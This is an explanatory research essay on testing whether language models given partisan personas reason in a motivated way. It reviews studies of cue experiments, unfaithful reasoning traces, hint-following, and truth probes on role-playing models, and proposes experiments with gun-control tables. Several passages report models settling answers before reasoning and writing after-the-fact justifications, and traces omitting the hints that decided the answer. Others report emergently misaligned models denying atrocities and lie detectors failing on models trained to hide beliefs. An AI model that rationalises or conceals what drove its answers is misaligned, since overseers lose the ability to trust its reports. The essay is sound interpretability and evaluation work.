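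Pate and colleagues published the most direct test of such cues on models in January 2026, mainly using models without a persona. They took their materials from four studies with 8,558 human participants in total:

| Topic | Cue meant to encourage loyalty | Cue meant to encourage accuracy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2007 energy law | Having to justify one's party affiliation | Having to justify one's opinion | 15 |
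| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicised scientific information | Warnings, corrections and requests for accuracy | 12 |
| Oil drilling and the DREAM Act, an immigration bill | Polarised parties | Parties that are not polarised | 26 |
| Tax cuts and an education bill | Polarised parties, or a personal stake in the issue | Neither of these | 20 |

In the energy study, the loyalty cue moved people towards their party's position, while the accuracy cue made no difference. In the fracking and nanotube study, warnings, corrections and requests for accuracy all restored some of the support lost to politicised information.

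Most of the ten models were small, such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each was to answer the questions 3,574 times, with at least 44 attempts per condition. Pate and colleagues used Kendall's τ to check whether the conditions that raised or lowered support among people did the same in the models.

Ten models and four studies would have given 40 such correlations, but there were only 22 because Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a study if it gave no answer more than 10% of the time in any condition. Three of the 22 were positive and statistically significant, though none was strong: 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.42 for Mistral 8x7B on the energy law, and 0.31 for Qwen2.5-7B on drilling and immigration.

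Models built to reason before answering accounted for 11 of the 18 exclusions for missing answers, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was excluded from all four studies. Whether a model answered also depended on the cue. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku had high rates of non-response only under the loyalty cue, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku had them when there was no cue. An accuracy instruction could therefore appear to change a persona's answers when it has only changed which questions the persona answers. Asking five of the models to give their reasons produced far more answers, but the answers were no closer to people's.

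In two of the studies, people and models also rated the arguments on each side. The models' ratings agreed moderately with people's on drilling and immigration and hardly at all on taxes and education. The correlation across conditions between people's support for a policy and how strong they found the arguments for it was 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. The models' correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.77. Finding an argument strong and still opposing the policy is not a mistake, though Pate and colleagues see the models' lower correlations as inconsistency.

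The drilling and immigration study came closest to having correct answers, because it labelled its arguments strong or weak. Most models did not consistently rate the strong ones higher. But the original researchers decided which arguments were strong, so a model that disagrees with them may just have different standards. Nothing else in the four studies has a correct answer, so although the experiments show that these models don't respond to the cues as people do, they don't show whether a cue distorted the models' reasoning.

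A model without a persona also has no party affiliation. Pate and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the models with Democrats wherever the original study split its results by party, since models tend to lean left. That is reasonable, but asking a model to justify an affiliation it doesn't have may still have very little effect.

Pate and colleagues repeated the fracking and nanotube study with personas based on the original participants' age, education, party, ideology and other characteristics. The personas changed the models' answers but did not bring them closer to the human pattern. Every correlation was below 0.24, and none was significant. They take this to suggest that motivational cues don't affect models even when the models have personas.

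I think that goes too far. The check used only one of the four studies, and in that study the models had supported the technologies almost unanimously in every condition, so a cue had little room to raise support. The check also compared averages over all the personas, so if a cue moved Republican and Democratic personas in opposite directions, the shifts could cancel out. Carbon nanotubes, half of the study's subject matter, are also not an obvious test of party loyalty.

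### One problem asked in three ways

A better test would use problems with checkable answers, such as the gun-control tables, and ask the model about each one in character, in character with an instruction to be accurate, and out of character. A researcher can copy the conversation after the persona's first answer and continue each copy differently, which is impossible with a person.

In one copy of the conversation, the researcher asks the persona to stay in character and state as accurately as possible what the table shows, adding that it is free to disagree with the study. This wording is meant to keep the model from reading "be accurate" as a request to drop the role or to agree with the study. In another copy, the researcher says that the role is over and asks the model for its own answer. In a third, the researcher repeats the original question, since a model may change its answer just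 because someone asks again.

Here are four invented results for incongruent tables, from a model that reads 95% of them correctly without a persona:

| In character | In character, with accuracy instruction | Out of character | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 95% | The persona gave its side's answer but could read the table |
| 60% | 60% | 95% | The persona misreads the table, or the model is imitating someone who would |
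| 60% | 60% | 60% | The model is sticking to its first answer or is still in the role |
| 60% | 78% | 95% | A mixture of the first two |

If a Republican persona answers accurately when asked to, that is consistent with its earlier errors being a performance of loyalty, provided that the model is still playing the role. The researcher can check this by next asking for the persona's opinion on gun control, which should still be firmly Republican.

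Greater effort could also explain the improvement. The researcher can test this by giving the same instruction with the skin-cream tables. If the persona improves just as much on those, the instruction has probably made it more careful in general. The researcher should also give the instruction to the model without a persona, to measure the instruction's effect on its own.

**Accuracy returns only when the role ends.** This result is the hardest to interpret. The model can read the table, but asking the persona to be accurate didn't make it do so, which counts against mere cheerleading. However, a model that is faithfully portraying a person who misreads tables should keep misreading them even when asked to be accurate. Stating in the prompt that the character is a trained statistician would make this kind of portrayal less likely. A correct answer out of character also doesn't show that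 the model had worked it out earlier, since it may have done the calculation only when the role ended.

If the error continues after the researcher ends the role, the model may be keeping its answers consistent, as seems to have happened when Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models revise an earlier answer. To check, the researcher can end the role in another copy of the conversation and then show a new table. If the model reads the new table correctly, it was probably repeating its earlier answer. If it makes the same kind of error, it may not have left the role. This can happen when the persona is in the system prompt and the request to stop comes from the user, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt priority. The system prompt should therefore say from the start that the role ends when the user says so.

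The researcher should run all of this on congruent tables as well. Every copy starts from the same answer to the same table, so it is easy to count the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If the accuracy instruction corrects 30 of 100 incongruent answers and makes none of the congruent ones wrong, the persona has become more accurate. If it also makes 30 congruent answers wrong, the model has probably treated the instruction as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

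## Locating the error between the question and the answer

Telling a persona to be accurate may show that it can correct an error, but not where the error arose. A persona that misreads a gun-control table may have calculated wrongly, calculated correctly and ignored the result, or never used the numbers. Asking for intermediate results and scoring each one helps to tell these cases apart.

### Scoring each step

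In one table, crime decreased in 75 of 298 cities with the ban and in 21 of 128 cities without it. The researcher asks for the two percentages (25.2% and 16.4%), then which is larger (the first), and then whether cities with the ban were more likely than cities without it to see a decrease or an increase (a decrease).

Each later step needs two scores, one for whether it is correct and one for whether it follows from the persona's previous step. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models fail on familiar puzzles, has annotators split every step into a premise and a conclusion for this reason. A wrong conclusion from a correct premise is a "deductive failure", and one from a wrong premise is a "compounded failure". A flawed premise can also lead to a correct conclusion by luck. For example, a persona might conclude that a decrease was more likely with the ban because 75 is more than 21.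 This conclusion is correct, but the persona would reach it by the same reasoning even if 3,000 cities had the ban.

Here are invented results for a model that reads 100 tables of each kind:

| Tables with | No persona | Persona, congruent | Persona, incongruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct percentages | 96 | 92 | 91 |
| Correct comparison as well | 95 | 91 | 90 |
| Correct verdict as well | 94 | 90 | 62 |

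With the persona, the model gets a few more calculations wrong on both congruent and incongruent tables. Almost all of the gap between the two comes from the last step, which the model with the persona gets wrong on 28 incongruent tables and only one congruent table.

Researchers should also check the steps behind correct answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems and used a program to check every step of the models' reasoning traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those traces had no arithmetic errors but used the wrong quantities, much like the persona that compares 75 with 21. Results from models this small are weak evidence of how often current models do this.

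### Three invented traces

Suppose a conservative persona wrongly answers that cities with the ban were more likely to see an increase in crime. Its trace might look like any of these:

| Trace | Percentages | Comparison | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | 15.2% and 16.4% | The second is larger | Decreases were less common with the ban |
| Contradiction | 25.2% and 16.4% | The first is larger | Cities with the ban were different to begin with |
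| No use of the data | None | None | Criminals ignore gun laws |

In a **miscalculation**, one digit is wrong and the later steps follow correctly from it. This could be an ordinary slip, a portrayal of someone bad at arithmetic, or a distortion. Slips and poor arithmetic should spoil results the persona welcomes about as often as results it doesn't, so distortion is more likely if the errors mostly remove unwelcome results. The persona may recheck its sums only when the result is unwelcome, which leaves convenient mistakes in place. The verdict may also have been fixed already when the model wrote a percentage to fit it.

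**Contradiction.** Poor arithmetic can't explain this trace, which is the closest of the three to motivated reasoning. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical example of a human supporter of gun control who calculates the ratios, finds them unwelcome and decides that the two groups of cities weren't comparable. That doubt is reasonable but doesn't change what the table shows. The researcher can count how often the persona raises the doubt on each kind of table. If it raises it on 40 of 100 incongruent tables and 5 of 100 congruent ones, it is applying a stricter standard to unwelcome results.

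The model may still be reproducing the persona's opinion, since it may have done the sums only because the prompt asked for them and then stated the view of the persona's party. Models will also reach some faulty verdicts without any persona. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) found that three models inferred causal links from data that showed none. Every step therefore needs its own no-persona baseline.

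If the trace never uses the data, the model seems to be reproducing the persona's opinion, but a model can use information without writing it down. Swapping the table's headings and checking whether the verdict changes is a better test than reading the trace.

### Asking for steps can change the answer

Researchers need both the step-by-step version and the ordinary one. A persona can't skip the calculation if the prompt demands it, so the step-by-step version measures whether the persona can use the table when it has to. The ordinary version measures whether it does so unprompted.

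Suppose a persona reads 60% of incongruent tables correctly in the ordinary version and 95% in the step-by-step version. It probably made its errors in the ordinary version by skipping the calculation or stopping early. But the request for percentages may also have made the prompt look like a mathematics test and weakened the persona.

Prescribing reasoning steps can also lower accuracy. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 classified 100 short texts as positive or negative. Its accuracy fell from 95% to 76% when the prompt included an instruction to break down the key indicators one by one. A researcher who included such an instruction only in the persona prompt would wrongly attribute the drop to the persona.

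A researcher can also ask for each step in a separate conversation. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that models' reasoning reflected their answers more faithfully when they answered subquestions this way than when they reasoned in one continuous text. In one conversation, the researcher could ask the persona what percentage 75 is of 298, without mentioning guns, and in another, give it both percentages and ask for the verdict. If the persona gets both right but fails on the full table, it probably has trouble choosing the relevant numbers or carrying the result through to the verdict.

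### The same question with and without a hint

Paired prompting compares a model's answer to a question with its answer to the same question plus something that might bias it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, used hints as the biasing element. They asked multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to each of the options in turn, and sorted the results like this:

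| Answer without the hint | Option hinted at | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | Motivated |
| A | B | A | Resistant |
| A | A | A | Aligned |

The model can also switch to an option that the hint didn't favour, but this was uncommon.

The tests used three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, and four benchmarks covering general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. One kind of hint attributed an answer to an expert. Another inserted an answer into the conversation as though the model had already given it, and the third placed an answer in a metadata tag. The models followed the inserted answers most often and the metadata least. They followed hints least often on algebra and more often on common-sense questions.

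"Motivated" has a narrower meaning here than in Kunda's work. It applies to any answer that changed to match the hint, whether or not the reasoning got worse. The label depends only on the two answers, so it includes switches from a wrong option to a correct one. A model that is unsure of its answer may also be right to follow an expert.

In both motivated and aligned cases, the model ends up agreeing with the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether one could tell the two apart without running the question again. They gave GPT-5-nano the prompt, the full trace and the answer, and asked how likely it was that the hint had decided the answer. They also trained classifiers on the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Some classifiers used activations from just before the trace began, and others from its end. For the expert and metadata hints, they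 left out traces containing "hint", "expert" or "metadata".

Classifiers that used activations from before the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole trace. Those that used activations from the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama. The pre-trace classifiers were also tested on separating motivated cases from a combined group of aligned and resistant ones. They scored 65 to 82%, depending on the model, benchmark and hint. This score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random motivated case above a random case from the combined group, so guessing would give 50%.

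The comparison favours the classifiers somewhat, because they learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano is a small model that received only instructions. A stronger reader might do better. The classifiers may also have detected the model's uncertainty about the question, since a model presumably gives up an answer more readily when it is unsure. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the classifiers rely on. The classifiers predict whether an answer depends on the hint, whereas truth probes separate true statements from false ones.

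### What a persona version would need

A hint gives the model an answer, but with a persona the model has to work out which answer suits the identity it was given. The hint results therefore don't show how a persona would affect the same models. To adapt the method, a researcher would use the result the model says it expects under each persona in place of the hinted option. The researcher would then check answers with and without the persona against the ground truth, and count switches from right to wrong separately from switches from wrong to right.

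Random answer switches are a bigger problem for personas than for Mirtaheri and Belkin's hints. With four options, random switches should land on the two other options about twice as often as on the hinted one. Switches to those two options were uncommon, so the hints probably caused most of the motivated cases. A gun-control table has only two possible answers, so on an incongruent table every switch from right to wrong looks motivated, including random ones.

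Counting only the answers that go from right to wrong when a persona is added overstates the persona's effect, because some answers change by chance. Suppose a model without a persona reads a set of incongruent tables correctly 80% of the time, and the researcher compares one answer with the persona to one without for each table. If the persona has no effect, 16% of the pairs will still go from right to wrong (0.8 × 0.2), and another 16% from wrong to right. If the persona lowers accuracy to 60%, 32% of pairs will go from right to wrong (0.8 × 0.4) and 12% from wrong to right (0.2 × 0.6). The persona's actual effect is the difference, 20 percentage points.

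Sampling each table many times under each condition shows where the effect occurs. With 50 answers per condition and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error for the effect on a single table is about ±16 points, so detecting smaller effects requires many tables. Mirtaheri and Belkin took one answer per prompt, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. This doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a trivial change of wording can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Gupta and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-3.5's scores varied between runs at this setting, so they averaged three runs.

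If the model answers immediately, a researcher can read the probability of the correct answer directly from its output. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compared 16 identities this way and detected an average difference of only 0.0027 in that probability. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, its answer depends on what it happens to write, so the researcher still has to sample repeatedly.

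Classifiers would also need a stricter test. A classifier could predict most errors just from the prompt, which shows that a Republican persona is looking at a table unfavourable to Republicans. The test should require the classifier to distinguish incongruent tables that the persona misreads from those the persona reads correctly, including tables on topics that weren't in the classifier's training data.

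### What a written trace leaves out

A model generates its reasoning trace like any other text, so the trace may not mention what decided the answer. Tests with planted hints show that it often doesn't. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as rarely as 25% of the time. It also cites a keyword search of output from 12 other models, which found that 87.5% of the thinking text acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A researcher who reads only the final answers may therefore miss influences that the thinking text mentions.

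Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", giving a plausible argument each time.

A model may settle on its answer before it writes the argument. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a software tool. A classifier could sometimes predict the decision from the model's activations before the reasoning trace began. Altering the activations along the direction associated with that decision changed what the model did in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the trace often justified the new one.

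How reliably a trace shows the model's reasoning depends on the difficulty of the problem. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where many questions need only recall, and on the harder GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, classifiers could usually predict the final answer long before a reader of the trace could. On GPQA Diamond, the trace kept closer pace with the classifiers' predictions, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Models backtracked almost only in traces where their internal confidence also shifted a lot, so these passages carry some information about the model's internal state. For a strong model, a gun-control table is probably closer to an easy MMLU question, which makes the trace a less reliable guide.

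Boppana and colleagues also cut traces short and asked the model to answer immediately. With a persona, the researcher could cut the trace just before the percentages. If the model already gives the verdict that suits the persona, and gives the same verdict after calculating, the calculation probably didn't matter. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a related test, inserting a mistake into the trace. Changing 25.2% to 15.2% and letting the persona continue would show whether its verdict depends on the figure.

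Resampling shows in more detail which steps of a trace affect the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small Qwen models continue from each step of a trace 50 times and recorded how often they reached the original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that share by more than 10 percentage points. One geometry solution contained two sentences saying there might be an error somewhere. One made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

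They also gave one of these models 100 moral questions, with and without a cue favouring one answer. At least one step mattered in 58% of the traces without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it, because the cue had usually settled the answer in advance. A persona with firm opinions might have the same effect on a political table, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Coding traces by hand

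In many studies, researchers sort traces into types by reading them or having another model do so. Du and colleagues found that models were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. On one set of problems, the best model without special training reached about a ninth of the achievable score. Training helped, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer.

Coding traces can also make similar failures look different. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models often departed from a source they had been given. When they did, Claude Sonnet's traces mostly contained arguments that the source was misinformation, while GPT-4o's typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Someone coding persona traces might call the first pattern motivated reasoning and the second carelessness, but the difference could come as much from how the models write traces as from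 how they reach answers.

When a model is given a persona, its reasoning trace may itself be part of the performance. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) told three models to think step by step in character while classifying possible hate speech. In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B, playing someone with no formal education, first decided in ordinary analytical prose that a post was probably offensive. After a reminder to think aloud as the character, the trace started again with "I ain't never been to school much" and reached the same classification. A coder who read only this monologue would be analysing text written in a character's voice after the model had chosen its answer. Yang and colleagues warn that the words their models gave as reasons may not reflect the models' internal activations.

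Hand-coding is most reliable for what is plainly in the text, such as a refusal, a wrong percentage or a verdict that contradicts the comparison before it. Gupta and colleagues found the refusals in their experiment by reading responses, but they could detect the persona's other effects only by comparing scores. Coders should not know which persona wrote a trace or which side the table favours, so the researcher should first remove phrases like "as a lifelong Republican". If coders label a trace as rationalisation, the researcher can test the label by changing the prompt so that the reason stated in the trace no longer applies. For example, a persona that dismisses the table because the cities weren't comparable should accept it when the prompt says that officials chose the cities for the ban at random.

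## Whether the model still represents the correct answer

Because a persona's written reasoning can be unreliable, researchers who can run the model themselves may also want to examine its activations. Suppose a conservative persona wrongly says a table shows that cities with a handgun ban were more likely to see crime increase. If the activations still distinguish the correct reading of the table from the incorrect one, the persona may have changed only what the model says.

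### How a truth probe works

A truth probe scores a statement by how closely the model's activations resemble those for known true statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short, uncontroversial statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They ran each statement through a model and recorded the activations at its end, in one of the model's layers (the successive stages of its processing). Their simplest probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones:

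**θ = μ(true) − μ(false)**

To score a new statement, the researcher multiplies each of its activations by the corresponding number in θ and adds up the results. A higher total means the statement looks more like the true ones. Many later studies instead use logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones.

Changing activations along this direction can change the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2-13B label translations as true or false. Adding θ to the activations for false statements moved the model's labels 85% of the way towards those it gave true statements. Subtracting θ from the activations for true statements moved the labels 97% of the way towards those it gave false statements.

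Raw scores have no natural zero, and chat formatting alone can shift them, so researchers rescale them:

**Calibrated score = (raw score − false average) / (true average − false average)**

The average false statement then scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. If the raw averages are −6 and +8, a statement with a raw score of 1 has a calibrated score of 7/14, or 0.5. A score of 0.5 means the statement is halfway between the averages, not that the model gives it a 50% chance of being true.

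### Historical characters and their false beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied truth probes to models playing 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Claude wrote 120 false statements the character would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light. Because all the statements are false, a difference between the two sets' probe scores can't be due to a difference in truth.

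The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B these personas in four ways:

- **Prompting.** A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- **Examples.** The prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model further on 300 answers in the character's voice.
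- **Character training.** They wrote a description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions written in character.

For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples in one narrow area (here, medical advice) makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

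They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they inserted a false claim as the model's own answer and then challenged it: "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Shift in calibrated score of false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
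| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe figure for character training may not be strictly comparable, because the paper elsewhere reports the same number as the shift for believed claims minus the shift for rejected ones. On Qwen, the probe shifts were smaller but in the same order.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting made Llama answer every identity question in character but did little to change what it represented as true. Models prompted to adopt personas also defended the characters' false beliefs less often than models fine-tuned to adopt them.

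The fine-tuned Llama defended 65% of true claims that its characters would have accepted, compared with 14% of the false claims they would have believed and 0.5% of those they would have rejected, so it wasn't simply backing down whenever it was challenged. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

The comparison with emergent misalignment is harder to interpret. The misaligned models' false claims denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, while the personas' claims were mostly outdated science. The misaligned models also defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, so some of the 56% probably reflects a general tendency not to back down.

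### Two results that seem to conflict

After fine-tuning, the false claims that the characters believed averaged a calibrated score of 0.43 on Llama, compared with 0.86 for true claims from the same era. Fine-tuning had added only 0.05, so the false claims must have started at about 0.38, presumably because outdated theories sound more plausible than most false statements. Role-play therefore seems to have changed very little.

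But Sturgeon and colleagues also report that every method protected the claims a character would believe, relative to those it would reject. The gap was 0.86 under prompting, which looks large next to a shift of 0.05, and 0.93 under fine-tuning. All 15 personas showed the gap under both methods.

The main reason is that the gaps are in raw probe units, not on the calibrated 0-to-1 scale. For the character-trained Llama, the gap was 0.56 in raw units and about 0.04 on the calibrated scale, apparently with the same probe. At the same ratio, the raw gap of 0.86 under prompting would be about 0.06. On Qwen, the calibrated gap under prompting was 0.03, and only 9 of the 15 personas showed it.

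A gap between two kinds of claims also doesn't mean that either moved towards "true". Prompting lowered the raw scores of every kind of statement:

| Kind of statement | Change under prompting |
|---|---|
| False, and the character would believe it | −0.91 |
| True, and the character would accept it | −1.61 |
| True, but discovered after the character's time | −1.73 |
| False, and the character would reject it | −1.88 |
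| Obviously false in any era | −1.99 |
| Simple fact, true in any era | −2.38 |

Probe scores generally fell, but scores for falsehoods the character believes fell 0.97 less than scores for those it rejects. Simple facts fell the most, although any character would accept them, so the general fall doesn't mean that the model came to doubt the statements. The added text may have shifted all the scores. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even context irrelevant to whether a statement is true can considerably change the statement's probe score.

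The figures in this table are also less reliable than the 0.86 because they come from layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues found that their probe did no better than chance on statements in chat format. The 0.86 comes from layer 56, where the probe ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time.

### What else a probe might measure

True statements also tend to be plausible, widely believed and consistent with the text around them, so a probe may pick up any of these properties instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely text from unlikely text. It did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets where the true statements were less likely, so plausibility alone can't explain their results. They acknowledge they couldn't separate truth from common belief, which is a particular problem for historical personas because many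 people once believed the false claims such a persona would make.

It is harder to rule out that a probe partly measures coherence, meaning how well a statement fits its surroundings. In a simplified setting, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that a truth direction can arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking whether a text is truthful helps a model predict what comes next. A probe trained on such a direction might partly measure coherence, and a prompt about Darwin's life would make Victorian claims fit better.

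Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by changing the biographical examples. On Llama, the gap was 0.88 with facts about the right character, 0.67 with facts about other characters and about 0.33 with general encyclopaedic facts, so most of the gap didn't depend on which character the model was playing. On Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap. These controls used examples rather than system prompts, so they don't directly test a prompt such as "You are a lifelong Republican".

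Two other checks give more reason to trust the probe. The direction separating claims the characters would believe from those they would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe wasn't just measuring what the character would say. The fine-tuned models also defended claims scoring one standard deviation above average about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for claims one standard deviation below.

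Obedience could also confound the results, since an in-character answer follows the instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models answer about 1,500 yes-or-no questions as flat-earthers, phrenologists and other characters who reject basic facts. The models produced these falsehoods themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues had placed their statements in the user's turn. The researchers then put both truthful and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

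On Llama, a probe like Marks and Tegmark's ranked truthful answers above false ones only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the incorrect one followed it, this kind of probe ranked the correct answer higher 7% of the time. Training the probe on chat-formatted statements raised the 61% to 89%. The best probe, at 98%, was also trained on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer.

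A bias towards obedient answers would make a persona seem to believe its own claims, so this bias can't easily explain why Sturgeon and colleagues found so little change under prompting. The 98% result, which comes from a better probe, supports their conclusion. It shows that a model playing a flat-earther still represents the difference between the facts and the character's errors, but it doesn't show that the model uses this difference when it answers.

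### Prompted and trained personas

Telling a model whom to play is different from telling it that something is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each false fact and used the most convincing one. With that prompt, standard truth probes mostly scored the false version as true and the real one as false. However, the model often abandoned the false fact when another model argued against it, so a belief can be very shallow even when it gets a high probe score. Training on documents written as though the fact were true produced beliefs that usually survived such arguments.

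Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated Qwen3-8B's activations into words and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. These words were common when the original model had a false fact in its prompt. After they trained the model to accept whatever facts appeared inside a special tag, the words were no more common for false facts than for true ones, even when the facts were not in the training data.

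Training a persona can also change more than how a model speaks. After character training, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Researchers therefore have less reason to assume that a model with a trained character still represents the correct answer. That assumption is also harder to check, because activation-based lie detectors work much less well on models trained to hold hidden beliefs (Cooney, 2026, *Did you lie?*).

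A long conversation can change these scores substantially without any training. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed to Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The scores for questions about chakras reversed, so that false answers scored as true, while those for general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a debate about whether language models are conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the model took each side.

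Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations were following its role and that its knowledge hadn't fundamentally changed. If so, after a Republican persona has argued about gun control for several turns, its party's claims might score as true in the model's activations, even though the model would drop those claims if it changed sides. This is another reason to start a new conversation for each problem.

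### Knowing a fact and reading a table

The historical statements test knowledge that the model acquired in training, but the model can't recall what a newly generated table of crime figures shows. It has to choose the right numbers, divide and compare, and a persona could interfere with any of these steps while leaving the model's stored knowledge intact. The results for prompted personas therefore don't show that their reasoning is sound. A probe also can't detect a correct answer that the model never worked out.

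Finding the correct answer in the activations doesn't prove that the persona suppressed it. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when models without a persona picked the wrong value from their prompt, a probe could still recover the right one in 74% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that recovering the right value this way doesn't identify why the model chose the wrong one. A model with a persona may answer wrongly to stay in character, or it may fail to use information it has. Only a comparison with the errors it makes without the persona can help to tell which.

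### Probing a persona while it solves a problem

No published experiment appears to have used truth probes on personas solving congruent and incongruent problems. A researcher could run this experiment with the gun-control tables and any capable model whose activations are accessible.

The researcher would first train a probe on correct and incorrect statements about neutral tables, including cases where the instructions demand the wrong answer. The researcher would then check that the probe works on political tables without a persona. If it doesn't, its scores under a persona will mean very little.

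Next, the researcher would give the persona a table and copy the conversation. One copy would continue with the statement that, in this table, crime was more likely to decrease in cities with the ban than in cities without it. The other would say "increase" instead. The useful measure is the difference between their scores:

**Separation = score of the correct statement − score of the incorrect statement**

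On the calibrated scale, separation should be about 1 without a persona. It is 0 if both statements score the same and negative if the incorrect statement scores higher. A persona prompt that lowers all scores equally won't change the separation, because both statements follow the same prompt. Comparing liberal and conservative personas on both versions of each table will also cancel most of the model's fixed political lean, as it does for accuracy.

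A model may need to write out the percentages before it can compare them, so the researcher should measure separation before the reasoning trace, after the percentages, and just before the verdict, both with and without a persona. Scoring the statement "25.2% is larger than 16.4%" would also show whether the comparison itself is intact.

The model should answer each table many times so that the researcher can compare right and wrong answers to the same table. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations from early in the reasoning did little to improve predictions of which questions a model would get right once question difficulty was taken into account, but they helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

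Here is what each explanation predicts just before the verdict:

| Explanation | Wrong answers | Separation on congruent tables | Separation on incongruent tables | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer withheld to stay in character | Incongruent tables | Near baseline | Near baseline | Accuracy may return when the persona is asked what the table shows |
| Opinion stated without using the table | Incongruent tables | Zero or positive | Zero or negative | Scores of the two statements don't change when the headings are swapped |
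| Imitated incompetence | Both | Near baseline if the model only acts, lower if it never does the sum | Same as congruent | The same happens with skin cream |
| Irrelevant wording | Both | Perhaps lower | Perhaps lower | A name or favourite colour has a similar effect |
| Distorted use of evidence | Mostly incongruent tables | Near baseline | Lower | Separation recovers when the evidence is stronger |

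Suppose separation is 0.9 without a persona, and a conservative persona reads only 60% of incongruent tables correctly. If separation is still 0.85 on the tables the persona gets wrong, the model has probably processed the table, and the persona has affected only the choice of answer. The researcher should check that separation is lower when the model makes errors without a persona. Otherwise, the persona's errors could be ordinary failures to use available information.

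A separation of 0.3 on incongruent tables and 0.9 on congruent ones would be consistent with distorted use of evidence, but it would be harder to interpret because the scores might only reflect the role, as they seemed to in Lampinen and colleagues' debate. The probe might also have missed a correct answer that the model represented. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which some internal representations changed a model's output even though three decoding methods had failed to find the answer in them.

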